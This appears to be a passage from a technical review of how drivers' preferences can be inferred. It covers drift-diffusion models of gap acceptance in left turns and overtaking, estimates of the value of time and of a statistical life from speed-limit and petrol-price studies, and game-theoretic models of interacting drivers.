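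The drivers in these tests were artificial, chose what to attend to once at the start, and had a reward that the analyst knew. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring reward and attention together to future work. Eye tracking could help with real drivers, since someone who never looked at the cyclist probably didn't decide to ignore them. But people can look at something without noticing it, so an analyst couldn't be sure what the driver knew even with a record of every glance.

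## Do drivers decide by accumulating evidence?

Evidence accumulation models explain both a driver's choice and the time it took. If one driver turns across traffic as soon as an oncoming car appears, and another watches the same car for two seconds before turning, a reward model that uses only the final choice cannot distinguish the two drivers, although the second was probably less sure.

### The drift-diffusion model

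The most common model of this kind, the drift-diffusion model, keeps one running total x. Evidence for going raises x, and evidence for waiting lowers it:

dx = v dt + σ dW

The model has five parts:

- The drift v is the average rate at which x changes. It is large when the evidence is clear and close to zero for a borderline gap.
- The noise σ sets the size of the random fluctuations, and dW is a random step that is as likely to go up as down.
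- The boundaries end the process. The driver goes when x reaches +a and waits when x reaches −a. A more cautious driver has boundaries that are farther apart.
- The starting bias is the value of x before any evidence arrives. A driver who starts above zero needs less evidence to go than to wait.
- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as spotting the car and moving a foot to the pedal. Researchers add it to the accumulation time to get the response time.

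Suppose that the drift is constant and x starts at zero. Every path that x can take to the "go" boundary has a mirror image that ends at the "wait" boundary. Without drift, the two paths would be equally likely. With drift, the path to "go" is exp(2va/σ²) times as likely as its mirror image, however long it takes and however much it wanders. The odds of going are therefore also exp(2va/σ²), so

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/σ²))

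This is the noisily optimal choice between two options. As *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out, the drift-diffusion model reduces to the economists' logit model when one ignores response times. If the drift is proportional to the difference in reward, v = c[R(go) − R(wait)], then

β = 2ca/σ²

The rationality parameter therefore rises with the driver's caution and falls with the noise. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a drift of this kind and models each option's value as a weighted sum of features, the same form as the usual driving reward.

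### What response times add

The average decision time in this model is (a/v) tanh(va/σ²). With σ set to one, three invented drivers compare as follows:

| Driver | Drift v | Boundary a | Picks the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, weak preference | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Hasty, weak preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 s |
| Hasty, strong preference | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |

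The first two drivers want the same things, but the second needs half as much evidence before deciding, which halves β. The first and third drivers make identical choices, but one takes four times as long as the other. Response times can therefore separate the strength of the evidence from the driver's caution when choices alone cannot.

Choices and response times still do not determine the scale of the reward, because doubling the drift v, the boundary a and the noise σ together changes neither. Researchers therefore usually set σ to one and measure drift in units of noise.

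Response times are most useful when choices are nearly certain. With a and σ at one, a drift of 2 produces the better choice 98.2% of the time and a drift of 4 produces it 99.97% of the time. Measuring that difference reliably would take hundreds of choices. But the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25 seconds, which is much easier to detect. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the fact that, with these values of a and σ, drift equals the average choice (coded +1 or −1) divided by the average decision time. They prove that for rewards that are weighted sums, the error grows exponentially with the size of the reward when only choices are used, but not with their method. Their experiments used simulated data and preferences between images. On the road, the advantage would be smaller if the analyst could not separate decision time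 from the time needed to see the car and press the pedal.

Response times can also help detect disagreement that doesn't show in pooled choices. In the earlier example, half the drivers preferred overtaking and half preferred staying in lane just as strongly, so together they looked indifferent. If a and σ are both 1 and the two groups' drifts are +1 and −1, these drivers would take 0.76 seconds on average, while indifferent drivers would take 1.00 second. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference in such mixed groups. The inference depends on knowing how cautious drivers are, because less cautious indifferent drivers, with slightly narrower boundaries, would also take 0.76 seconds on average.

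### Turning left across traffic

In real traffic, the evidence changes while the driver is deciding. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, therefore made the drift depend on where the oncoming car is at each moment:

v(t) = α[T(t) + w·d(t) − g_crit]

Here T(t) is the time until the car arrives, d(t) is its distance, and w converts that distance from metres to seconds. The sum T + wd is the generalised gap. Evidence favours going when this gap exceeds the critical value g_crit and waiting when it is below. The parameter α sets how strongly the gap affects the drift relative to the noise.

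The boundaries in this model also shrink as the car approaches:

b(t) = ±b₀ / (1 + exp(−k(T(t) − T₀)))

The boundaries are close to ±b₀ when the car is many seconds away, fall to half that when it is T₀ seconds away, and approach zero as it gets closer. The parameter k sets how quickly they narrow. This narrowing represents urgency, since a driver who keeps watching uses up the time needed to make the turn.

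Sixteen drivers each made 120 left turns in a simulator. An oncoming car appeared the moment they stopped at the junction, 90, 120 or 150 metres away and four, five or six seconds from arriving. They turned in front of it in 47% of the 1,878 turns analysed, and more often when it was farther away or would take longer to arrive. They also took longer to press the accelerator when the car was further from arriving in time.

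Constant boundaries don't explain that last result. More time before the other car arrives is stronger evidence for going, so drivers should reach the "go" boundary sooner, not later. Shrinking boundaries explain the result because drivers also need less evidence when the car will arrive soon.

Zgonnikov and colleagues compared their model with two simpler ones, both with constant boundaries. One also had constant drift. Both simpler models fitted the choices as well as the full model, so the choices alone give no reason to prefer the full model. But neither simpler model reproduced the effect of arrival time on response time. Zgonnikov and colleagues conclude that changing drift and shrinking boundaries are both essential. Their comparison supports only the shrinking boundaries, because they did not report a model with constant drift and shrinking boundaries.

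They also fitted the model to eight of the nine combinations of time and distance and predicted the ninth, repeating this for each combination. The predictions of average choices and response times were mostly close. They were worst for a car 150 metres and four seconds away, which would be travelling at 135 km/h. Predicting combinations left out of the fit is better evidence for the model than fitting the original data well, although these predictions concern the average driver. When fitted to individual drivers, the model described most of them well and one poorly.

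The experiment has no response times for decisions to wait, because a driver who decides to wait stays still. Half of the model's response-time predictions therefore went untested.

### What button presses and confidence ratings showed

The experiment with 17 drivers and a truck blocking the view supplied the missing times, because participants pressed a button for either choice. In *How Sure is the Driver?* (2024), Bontje and Zgonnikov fitted a version in which the boundaries shrink with the generalised gap rather than with time alone. With w at 0.109 and g_crit at 14.0, the fitted parameters imply these values at the moment the car appears:

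| Oncoming car | Generalised gap minus g_crit | Drift | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 s, 70 m | −0.87 | −0.97 | ±0.58 |
| 6.5 s, 70 m | 0.13 | 0.15 | ±0.72 |
| 5.5 s, 90 m | 1.31 | 1.47 | ±0.88 |
| 6.5 s, 90 m | 2.31 | 2.59 | ±1.01 |

The drift then falls as the car approaches. Even in the last row, it reaches zero after about 0.9 seconds, and from then on the evidence favours waiting. A driver who hesitates over a good gap therefore becomes steadily more likely to reject it.

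This should make decisions to wait slower than decisions to go. Bontje and Zgonnikov report no evidence of a difference in average response times, but their test seems to apply to a car at zero distance that arrives in zero seconds. For the gaps they used, their regression implies that "wait" responses were 0.6 to 0.8 seconds slower.

The boundaries are 1.7 times as wide in the last row as in the first, so by the constant-drift formula β would also be 1.7 times as high. A driver facing a short gap would choose more randomly, and would sometimes accept a gap that they would reject with more time to think. An analyst inferring rewards with one β for all gaps would partly mistake these hurried choices for a lack of concern about safety.

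The fitted non-decision time averaged 1.51 seconds, and typical "go" responses took about 1.5 to 1.8 seconds according to the regression, so accumulation would account for only a few tenths of a second in these decisions. The rest presumably includes finding the car as the truck moves away and pressing the button, but it could also include thinking that the model does not describe.

Bontje and Zgonnikov compared the drift-diffusion model with a race model, in which evidence for "go" and evidence for "wait" build up separately and the first total to reach its boundary determines the decision. The race model had a slightly lower fitting error (1.45 against 1.53) but used ten parameters instead of seven. The data on choices and response times were not enough to determine which model was right.

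The two models make different predictions about confidence. After each turn, drivers rated how sure they had been on a scale from 1 to 5. They were more confident about going when the gap was large and more confident about waiting when it was small. They were also less confident in slower decisions. Bontje and Zgonnikov calculated confidence from the evidence total in each model, either at the moment of decision or one second later.

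| Model | Error in confidence, at the decision | Error in confidence, one second later |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion | 0.403 | 0.107 |
| Race | 0.258 | 0.274 |

In the best model, a single total of evidence keeps accumulating after the driver has decided. But the drivers gave their ratings after completing the turn, an average of three seconds after first seeing the car if they went and six seconds if they waited. By then they knew the outcome, which could have changed their ratings even if accumulation had stopped at the decision. Changes of mind provide some independent support for continued accumulation. In 3.4% of decisions, drivers did the opposite of what they had indicated, usually pressing "go" and then waiting. Bontje and Zgonnikov left these cases out of the fitting, though later evidence probably mattered most in them.

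### Overtaking on a two-lane road

An overtaking driver is already moving when the decision begins. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2023), in *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking*, studied how that initial speed affects the decision. They fitted eight versions of the drift-diffusion model to 1,758 decisions that 25 drivers had made in an earlier simulator experiment, with an oncoming car 160 or 220 metres away. They checked each version against six patterns in the data, such as faster drivers accepting more gaps and taking less time to accept them.

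Three versions reproduced all six patterns, and all three had a starting bias that depended on the driver's speed. Versions with a constant bias could not consistently reproduce the effect of speed on response times, even when speed affected the drift. In the fitted models, therefore, drivers who are already going fast lean towards overtaking before they assess the gap. "Bias" may be the wrong word, since a faster car needs less time to pass and a reward model would count the driver's speed as a good reason to overtake.

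For *In the driver's mind* (2024), Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov collected new data from 30 drivers and modelled 3,184 of their decisions. The oncoming car was 240 or 280 metres and six or ten seconds away. They refitted the best version from 2023 and three alternatives, and checked them against ten patterns.

| Boundaries | Starting bias | Patterns reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Constant | 4 of 10 |
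| Constant | Constant | 9 of 10 |
| Shrinking (best version in 2023) | Depends on own speed | 7 of 10 |
| Constant | Depends on own speed | 10 of 10 |

The speed-dependent bias helped again, but the shrinking boundaries made the model worse. The best model from the 2023 study reproduced neither the longer response times for rejected gaps nor the increase in response times when the oncoming car had longer to arrive. Shrinking boundaries had allowed the left-turn model to reproduce the second pattern. Urgency may matter less when the oncoming car is so far away. The 2023 study had not tested constant boundaries.

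The scores make the weaker versions look better than they were. The worst version reproduced four patterns, but in all four some factor had no effect, and a model can reproduce such a pattern by not responding to that factor. Comparing the response times also requires care, because the researchers measured the two decisions differently. They timed acceptances until the car accelerated by more than 3 m/s², and rejections until the car started back towards its lane. This may account for some of the 1.15 seconds by which rejections were slower.

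The 2024 experiment could have been a strong test of changing drift. In two-thirds of the conditions, the oncoming car braked for two seconds and then regained its speed. If drivers were tracking the gap closely, this should have encouraged them to overtake. The braking had no detectable effect on choices or response times, even at 5 m/s². Mohammad and colleagues suggest that drivers could not see it because of the distance or the simulator screen. The result therefore does not count against accumulation, but leaves the assumption of changing evidence untested in overtaking.

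### The state of the evidence

The 2026 review *Knowing When to Move* covers 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation to drivers and pedestrians. Nearly all use the drift-diffusion model or a variant of it, and only Bontje and Zgonnikov also tested a race model. Researchers have therefore compared many versions of the drift-diffusion model with each other, but rarely with a different kind of model.

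The most relevant alternative to evidence accumulation is a fixed threshold, in which the driver reacts as soon as the evidence at a single moment is strong enough. Of the seven publications that compare the two, five favour accumulation, one finds a partial improvement, and one favours the threshold. These results support accumulation as an explanation of when people respond, but the support is limited because only three of the five favourable publications fitted both models to the same data, and two of the five analysed the same experiment.

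Accumulation models have no general advantage over other models in predicting what people do. In one comparison, an accumulation model predicted whole trajectories better than data-driven models but did no better at predicting whether drivers would accept a gap. In a 2018 braking study by Xue and colleagues, an ordinary multilevel regression fitted the response times better than the accumulation model did. The regression used all the data, so the comparison is not a fair test of prediction, but it shows that a model can fit well without a theory of how people decide.

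Findings on urgency also conflict. Shrinking boundaries improved some models of pedestrians and left-turning drivers but not others. Two studies that estimated the boundaries separately for each condition found a U-shape, with people needing the least evidence at intermediate arrival times. A boundary that only shrinks as a car approaches cannot produce this pattern.

Most of the evidence comes from simulators and laboratories. Only seven of the 28 publications use recordings of real traffic or compare their results with them, and the left-turn and overtaking experiments described here are not among the seven. In real rear-end emergencies, drivers responded sooner when the situation became critical more quickly. Accumulation predicts this pattern, unlike a fixed delay, but the studies that found the pattern did not fit an accumulation model to those responses.

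Fourteen of the 28 publications fitted one set of parameters to everyone's data, and only ten tested a model on data not used to fit it. Twenty-three share an author with the review, so its writers have a stake in the field, but they disclose this and are frank about the limits of their own work.

### Is drift a difference in reward?

*ResponseRank* (2025) explains that studies of preferences often make drift proportional to the difference in value between two options. If this holds for drivers, a fitted drift measures how much better going is than waiting, in units of noise. The left-turn equation is compatible with this reading because its drift is zero when the generalised gap equals g_crit, where a driver with no starting bias would be indifferent. A driver who gains more from going should have a lower g_crit.

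The equation can also describe perception without reference to reward. In fog, a driver might have the same g_crit but a lower α, because the driver sees less with each glance. The distance weight w may likewise reflect misjudged time rather than a preference.

The fitted distance weights give some reason to doubt that drivers have a stable preference between time and distance. One metre was worth 0.109 seconds in the left-turn experiment with button presses, 0.11 seconds in the first overtaking study and 0.52 seconds in the second. The tasks and distances differed, and the first overtaking experiment did not control arrival time separately, so its weight is probably uncertain. Still, the weights from the two overtaking studies differ nearly fivefold, and an analyst who transferred the weight from one to the other would badly misjudge how drivers trade time against distance.

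A starting bias causes a different problem, because it changes choices without changing the drift. Suppose the evidence is balanced but the driver starts halfway from the neutral point to the "go" boundary. The driver then goes 75% of the time. A noisily optimal model with β at one would fit this with a reward for going that is 1.1 points higher than the reward for waiting. That is a mistake if the bias comes from a habit of going first, which is not a preference for this particular gap. If the bias reflects the driver's own speed, it may well belong in the reward.

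The most direct evidence that drift reflects value comes from pedestrians. The 2026 review describes a study in which Ma and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity while people decided whether to cross a road. The recordings were more consistent with a drift based on the expected utility of crossing than with one based on the vehicle's arrival time. This test is useful because it doesn't rely on the choices and response times used to fit the model. However, it is a single study, and the review lists no similar test with drivers.

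Even if drift is a difference in reward, these gap models cannot recover separate weights for safety, comfort and progress. A driver with a high g_crit may fear a crash, dislike accelerating hard or be in no hurry. To distinguish these motives, an analyst would have to replace the generalised gap with separate features for each goal and record drivers in situations where those features vary independently.

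## What value of time and safety do speed and gap choices reveal?

Economists have long inferred drivers' preferences from choices in which some of the costs have a known price. For example, if drivers slow down when petrol gets more expensive, economists can compare the money they save with the minutes they lose. This is the same kind of inference as IRL, and economists usually make the strong assumption that drivers know every cost and choose the best speed.

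The value of time is the money a person would give up to save an hour of travel. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people would give up for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, their VSL is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death.

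### The best speed

Let W be the value of time per hour, L the VSL, and p(v) the risk of death per kilometre at speed v. G(v) and F(v) are the costs of fuel and expected fines per kilometre. A kilometre takes 1/v hours, so it costs the driver

C(v) = W/v + L·p(v) + G(v) + F(v)

At the best speed, going slightly faster or slower makes no difference to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives

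W/v² = L·p′(v) + G′(v) + F′(v)

The left side is the value of the time saved by driving 1 km/h faster. The right side is the added cost of risk, fuel and fines.

If a driver's time is worth $20 an hour, going 1 km/h faster at 100 km/h saves time worth about 20/100², or $0.002, per kilometre. Ignoring fuel and fines, a driver with a value of statistical life of $10 million should stop speeding up when another 1 km/h adds 0.002/10,000,000, or 2 in 10 billion, to the risk of death per kilometre.

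For comparison, the federal road safety agency NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the US death rate in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, or 68 per 10 billion vehicle kilometres. The monthly rates for rural interstates average about 0.66 per 100 million miles, or 41 per 10 billion kilometres. On such a road, the driver should therefore stop speeding up when going 1% faster would raise the average risk by about 5%.

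Official values give similar thresholds. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) sets the value of a statistical life at $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025. The department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses the 2024 figure and values time at $21.80 per person-hour. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a federal value of $28.20 for personal trips between cities.

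| Value of time per hour | VSL | Added risk at which to stop (per 10 billion km) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 million | 2.0 |
| $21.80 | $13.7 million | 1.6 |
| $28.20 | $13.7 million | 2.1 |

The condition is one equation with two unknowns, W and L. An analyst who knows a driver's speed and how risk rises with it can calculate only the ratio of W to L, unless the equation also includes a known monetary cost, such as fuel or fines. The best-known studies therefore assume one value and calculate the other.

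### States that raised their speed limits

In 1987, the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, estimated the effects by comparing states that did so with seven north-eastern states that kept the old limit. The higher limit raised average speed by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, and the fatality rate by about 35%. The states that raised the limit saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each additional death.

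Ashenfelter and Greenstone valued those hours at the average wage, which gives $1.54 million per death in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error about a third as large. They treated this figure as an upper bound on the VSL, because a state that valued a life more highly would have kept the lower limit. Their 2002 working paper, which had complete data for 21 adopting states, also used differences between states to estimate the VSL itself. Those estimates were mostly below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

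At $21.80 an hour, 125,000 hours are worth $2.7 million, a fifth of the official VSL for the same year. Under the official values, a higher speed limit should save about 628,000 hours for each additional death. Either the higher limit saved too little time to justify the deaths, or the states that chose it valued lives far less than the government now does.

The states may also have misjudged the risk. If they had expected deaths to rise by 10% instead of 35%, they would have expected 3.5 times as many hours saved per death, and the upper bound would be $5.4 million. Valuing time at half the wage, a common estimate, instead of the full wage would halve the bound for a 35% rise to $0.77 million.

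The choice was also made by state governments, which face different costs from drivers. *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways?* (van Benthem, 2011) separated the two sets of costs by comparing similar highways within California, Oregon and Washington after the limits changed in 1987 and 1996. Raising a limit by 10 mph increased speeds by 3 to 4 mph and fatal accidents by 34% to 60%. If drivers count only their own costs, going faster is worthwhile for anyone with a VSL of up to $6.0 million. When van Benthem added the costs to everyone else, including illness from pollution, the higher limit was worthwhile only with a VSL below $0.9 million. An analyst who does not know whose costs a driver considers could therefore be wrong about the VSL by a factor of more than six.

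van Benthem also criticises Ashenfelter and Greenstone for comparing states with different weather and driving conditions, without control variables. The within-state comparison avoids much of this problem and still finds a large rise in fatal accidents, so the 35% is probably not just a product of those differences.

An article in Access Magazine suggests the opposite. Across all roads, the fatality rate in states that raised their speed limits fell by 4.68% in 1987 and another 1.55% in 1988. In the other states, it hardly changed in 1987 and fell by 2.55% in 1988. Faster interstates could lower a state's overall rate by attracting traffic from more dangerous roads, though van Benthem found such shifts to be only a minor concern. The article also cautions that these raw figures do not control for other differences between the states.

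### What petrol prices add

Drivers can spend less on petrol by slowing down, so analysts can estimate the value of drivers' time from how speeds change with petrol prices. *Value of time* (Wolff, 2014) used hourly speeds in both directions at four sites on rural highways in Washington State between 2005 and 2008, when petrol cost between $1.83 and $4.41 a gallon. The sites were flat, straight and uncongested, with a 70 mph limit. Wolff excluded hours with rain, frost, poor visibility or unusually slow traffic. The main estimate comes from 9,390 hourly averages on weekday afternoons. When petrol rose by $1 a gallon, average speed fell by 0.27 mph.

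This result depends on careful controls. When Wolff used weekly night-time averages without controlling for the month, higher petrol prices seemed to raise speeds by 0.46 mph, because petrol is more expensive in summer, when people also drive faster. An earlier study of Los Angeles found no effect on uncongested roads, while one in Oregon found a drop of 0.32 mph, close to Wolff's figure.

Wolff estimates the value of time by considering a driver who covers 70.82 miles and slows from 70.82 to 70.55 mph when petrol rises from $3 to $4. The trip takes 14 seconds longer and saves 4.6 cents of petrol. With 1.2 people in the average car, that gives a value of $10.02 per person-hour. Slower driving also lowers the risk of crashes, which adds $1.50, and of fines, which adds $1.17. Wolff's range is $10.02 to $12.70, or 45% to 63% of the average wage.

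However, the measured response to petrol prices has almost no effect on this answer. A driver who slows down more saves more petrol and loses more time, in nearly the same proportion. Wolff's calculation simplifies to

W = P·g′·S₁S₂/n

where P is the new petrol price, g′ is the extra petrol per mile for each extra mph, S₁ and S₂ are the old and new speeds, and n is the number of people in the car. With Wolff's numbers, this is 4 × 0.0006018 × 70.82 × 70.55 / 1.2 = $10.02. If drivers had slowed by a full 1 mph instead of 0.27, the result would have been $9.92. The estimate thus comes almost entirely from the petrol price, the fuel curve and the average speed, together with the assumption that this speed is optimal.

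The measured response tests that assumption, and the simplest version of the model fails. If drivers weighed only time against petrol, and petrol use rose at a constant rate with speed, the best speed would be proportional to 1/√P, where P is the petrol price. A rise from $3 to $4 would slow traffic from 70.8 to about 61 mph. The actual change was about 35 times smaller. Something else must keep drivers near 70 mph, and the obvious candidates are the speed limit, a steep increase in perceived danger or fines, and habit.

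Wolff doubts that drivers consciously calculate the best speed, and suggests that high petrol prices mainly make them pay more attention to wasted fuel. If so, the $10.02 estimate does not measure a preference in the sense the model requires. It is still plausible, since other methods give values of time averaging around half the wage, but that agreement could be a coincidence.

The correction for crashes also requires assuming a VSL, so the study cannot estimate one. The appendix, *Online Web Based Supplemental Material of Value of Time* (Wolff, 2014), uses VSLs from $2.1 million to $5.8 million and two estimates of how deaths rise with speed, which give corrections of $1.00 to $3.33 an hour. The correction for fines ranges from $0.62 to $2.10 an hour, depending on how far above the limit a driver has to go to get a ticket. Combining the extremes gives a value of time between $11.64 and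 $15.45 an hour.

### How wrong assumptions change the estimates

Suppose a driver has a value of time of $20 an hour and a VSL of $10 million, and chooses to drive at 100 km/h. An analyst who knows the value of time and the true risk infers the VSL by dividing $0.002 by the added risk of death at that speed. Each row below changes one thing the analyst does not know about.

| What the analyst misses | Added risk at the chosen speed (per 10 billion km) | Inferred VSL |
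|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | $10 million |
| Driver believes the added risk is half its true size | 4 | $5 million |
| Driver believes speeding saves twice as much time as it does | 4 | $5 million |
| Driver ignores other people, who suffer half the added deaths | 4 | $5 million |
| Extra fuel and fines cost $0.001 per km | 1 | $20 million |

Drivers may well misjudge both risk and time. Overweighting small probabilities, as in prospect theory, would raise the inferred VSL, while a belief that crashes happen only to worse drivers would lower it. Over ten kilometres, going from 50 to 60 km/h saves two minutes, but going from 100 to 110 saves only 33 seconds. Tscharaktschiew (2016), in *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior*, argues that drivers overestimate such savings and so drive faster than is best even for themselves. An analyst who assumes that drivers know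 the true saving would conclude that they value time more, or safety less, than they do.

Many road deaths are of people other than the driver. NHTSA estimates that drivers, excluding motorcyclists, made up 48% of people killed on US roads in 2025, and that pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles made up 22%. The average death rate therefore overstates the driver's own risk, although many drivers presumably care about their passengers and at least somewhat about strangers.

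Fuel and fines have the opposite effect, because they slow people down for reasons unrelated to safety. Wolff's fuel curve implies that at $3 a gallon, each extra km/h at motorway speeds adds about $0.0007 per kilometre in petrol alone, a third of the value of the time saved. *Managing Speed*, an American study of speed limits, says that limits and enforcement often strongly influence how fast people drive, so that drivers weigh time against penalties more than against danger. Fosgerau (2005) models that trade-off in *Speed and Income*. If drivers choose speed this way, their speed provides no information about their VSL.

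Tarko (2009) makes the weaker assumption that drivers choose the speed with the lowest perceived disutility from time, danger and enforcement, so they need not know the true risk. Tarko fitted the model to cars and trucks on four-lane rural and suburban roads in Indiana. Matsuo and Hirobata (2013) explain in *Fundamental Researches on a Desired Speed Selection Model* that Tarko used vehicles that were not following another, so that drivers would be travelling at the speed they wanted.

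This approach is more realistic, but it cannot separate the VSL from the perceived risk, because any model of this kind multiplies the two to get the cost of danger. If drivers slow down on a road with many driveways, their speed reveals only the product. *Managing Speed* adds that some motorists are not aware of trading safety against time. The model could still hold, since people can make this trade-off without thinking about it, but their lack of awareness makes precise optimisation harder to believe.

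### Waiting time against risk at a junction

A driver waiting at a junction makes a similar trade between waiting time and risk. *A decision model for gap acceptance and capacity at intersections* (Pollatschek, Polus and Livneh, 2002) assumes that a driver on the minor road accepts a gap when the benefit of entering outweighs the risk. If rejecting a gap means waiting another ten seconds, and the driver's time is worth $20 an hour, entering now is worth 5.6 cents. With a VSL of $10 million, the driver should refuse any gap that adds more than about 6 in a billion to the risk of death. At the average US death rate, that is roughly the risk of driving 800 metres.

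The cost of waiting depends on the traffic. If cars arrive at random at a rate of q per second and the driver accepts only gaps of at least T seconds, the average wait is

(e^(qT) − 1)/q − T

In an invented example, we can calculate how much risk a driver should be willing to accept to use a threshold of six seconds instead of seven:

| Cars per hour | Average wait, 6 s threshold | Average wait, 7 s threshold | Acceptable added risk of death (per billion crossings) |
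|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4.3 s | 6.3 s | 1.1 |
| 1,200 | 13.2 s | 20.9 s | 4.3 |

A driver should accept about four times as much added risk when traffic is twice as heavy. An analyst who ignores traffic volume would wrongly infer that drivers at busy junctions care less about safety.

Pollatschek and colleagues also let the shortest acceptable gap depend on how long the driver has waited. After a long wait, some drivers take a gap shorter than one they rejected earlier. This is hard to explain if drivers have fixed preferences and know the traffic volume, and cars arrive at random. The threshold should then stay the same, because drivers can't recover the time already waited and the expected wait ahead hasn't changed.

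A driver who rejects one gap and later accepts a shorter one may be growing impatient, which raises the value of time. Or the driver may have learned from the wait that traffic is heavier than it looked, which makes accepting a shorter gap sensible even if preferences have not changed. Noise could also produce the occasional reversal. Varying traffic volume and waiting time separately in a simulator, and telling drivers the volume, would help distinguish these explanations.

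The value of a statistical life is harder to estimate from gaps than from speeds. The analyst needs the probability of death for each length of gap, but when a driver accepts too short a gap, somebody usually brakes, and fatal crashes at any one junction are too rare to give a reliable estimate. The critical gap, the shortest a driver will accept, is also difficult to estimate. Daganzo tried in 1981 to separate variation in one driver's critical gap from differences between drivers, and concluded that the problem seemed "inherently inestimable". A critical gap in seconds can still be useful for predicting traffic without being converted into money.

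### Giving reward weights a price

Expressing reward weights in money could give them a scale that trajectory data don't provide. Suppose a model with β set to one gives a driver 0.5 points for each second saved and −1 point for each hard brake. From the driving data alone, we can infer only that a hard brake is as bad for the driver as losing two seconds. If the driver's time is worth $20 an hour, a second is worth 0.56 cents, so a point is worth 1.1 cents, as is avoiding a hard brake. The random part of the driver's choices has a standard deviation of 1.28 points, or about 1.4 cents.

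Suppose a second driver's fitted weights are all half as large. If this driver also values time at $20 an hour, a point is worth 2.2 cents and the random part 2.8 cents, so the second driver's choices are twice as noisy in dollars as the first driver's. If the second driver values time at only $10 an hour, both drivers' choices are equally noisy in dollars. We can't tell which is true from an average value of time in economic studies, because the comparison requires a value for each driver. A dollar also matters less to a rich driver than to a poor one, so equal noise in dollars need not mean equal noise in well-being.

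A better experiment would include money in the choices. An experimenter could pay people in a simulator different amounts for each second saved and estimate the weight on money along with the other weights. Dividing every weight by the weight on money would express the whole reward in dollars, and the weight on money would be β, measured per dollar.

Converting weights to money also shows which ones are implausible. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision penalty at 10 points in their motorway study. On the scale of this example, that would equal 20 seconds or 11 cents, less than the cost of repairing a dented bumper. A death valued at $10 million would need a penalty of 900 million points. The small penalty can still work in a model that only has to rule out simulated collisions. A model with a realistic penalty would also need accurate crash probabilities, because an error of one in a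 billion in the risk of death would change an option's reward by 0.9 points.

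## Which rationality assumption fits observed driving best?

Most of the assumptions described so far have outperformed an alternative in at least one study. But the studies differ in the alternatives, roads, features and measures of success they use, so their results don't establish an overall ranking.

### What a fair test needs

To compare two rationality assumptions fairly, an analyst has to give both models the same features and the same set of options, because adding near-copies of an option can change the predictions as much as changing the choice model does. The analyst should also refit the reward weights under each assumption, since weights chosen to suit one put the other at a disadvantage.

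Held-out likelihood is a better score than accuracy because it penalizes confident errors, which could mislead an automated car that relies on the model. Suppose two models each predict nine out of ten decisions correctly. Model A assigns the real choice a probability of 90% in those nine cases but only 1% in the tenth. Model B assigns it 70% in the nine and 30% in the tenth. The log-likelihood is −5.6 for A and −4.4 for B, so the recorded choices are about three times as probable under B.

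A model with more parameters usually fits better even if the extra parameters describe nothing real. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

Here k is the number of parameters, L is the likelihood, and lower values are better. Each new parameter must therefore raise the log-likelihood by more than one to improve the score. Testing on held-out data makes a similar correction, but only if the analyst holds out whole drivers or whole encounters, as the neural network's results in the roundabout study showed.

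The test also needs two baselines. The first is an expected-utility model with the same features and noisy choice rule. Comparing against it shows whether distorted probabilities or a short horizon improve the predictions. The second always predicts the most common action, and it can be hard to beat because drivers mostly carry on with what they are doing.

Finally, the models have to be compared on the same task. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish open-loop use, where a model makes one fixed forecast from the starting situation, from closed-loop use, where it gets new observations at every step. Open-loop scores are not comparable with closed-loop scores.

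### How game models treat the other driver

The largest comparisons on real traffic concern a question that earlier sections only touched on, which is how drivers reason about each other.

In a level-k model, a level-0 driver considers only their own possible outcomes. One version picks the option with the highest possible payoff (maxmax), and another the option with the highest worst-case payoff (maxmin). A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is at level 0 and responds to that. Quantal level-k adds noisily optimal choice.

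In a Nash equilibrium, each driver's action is the best response to the other's. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, neither driver randomises. Under Nash equilibrium with quantal errors, drivers aim for an equilibrium action but sometimes pick another, and they pick an action less often the more utility they would lose by it.

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), drivers also expect the other driver to make errors. The probability that driver i picks action a is

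Pᵢ(a) ∝ exp(β Σ Pⱼ(b) Rᵢ(a,b))

where the sum runs over the other driver's actions b. The same formula gives Pⱼ from Pᵢ, so the analyst has to find probabilities that satisfy both equations at once.

In an invented example, one driver wants to turn left in front of another. The turning driver gets 2 points for going if the oncoming driver slows down, −4 for going if the oncoming driver keeps speed, and 0 for waiting. The oncoming driver gets 0 for slowing down. Keeping speed is worth 1 point to them if the other driver waits and −4 if the other driver goes. With β at one, the models predict:

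| Model of the turning driver | What the oncoming driver is expected to do | Chance of going |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, best case | Not considered | 88% |
| Level 0, worst case | Not considered | 2% |
| Level 1, other driver looks at the best case | Keep speed | 2% |
| Level 1, other driver looks at the worst case | Slow down | 88% |
| Nash with quantal errors | Either | 50% |
| QRE | Slow down, with 96% probability | 86% |

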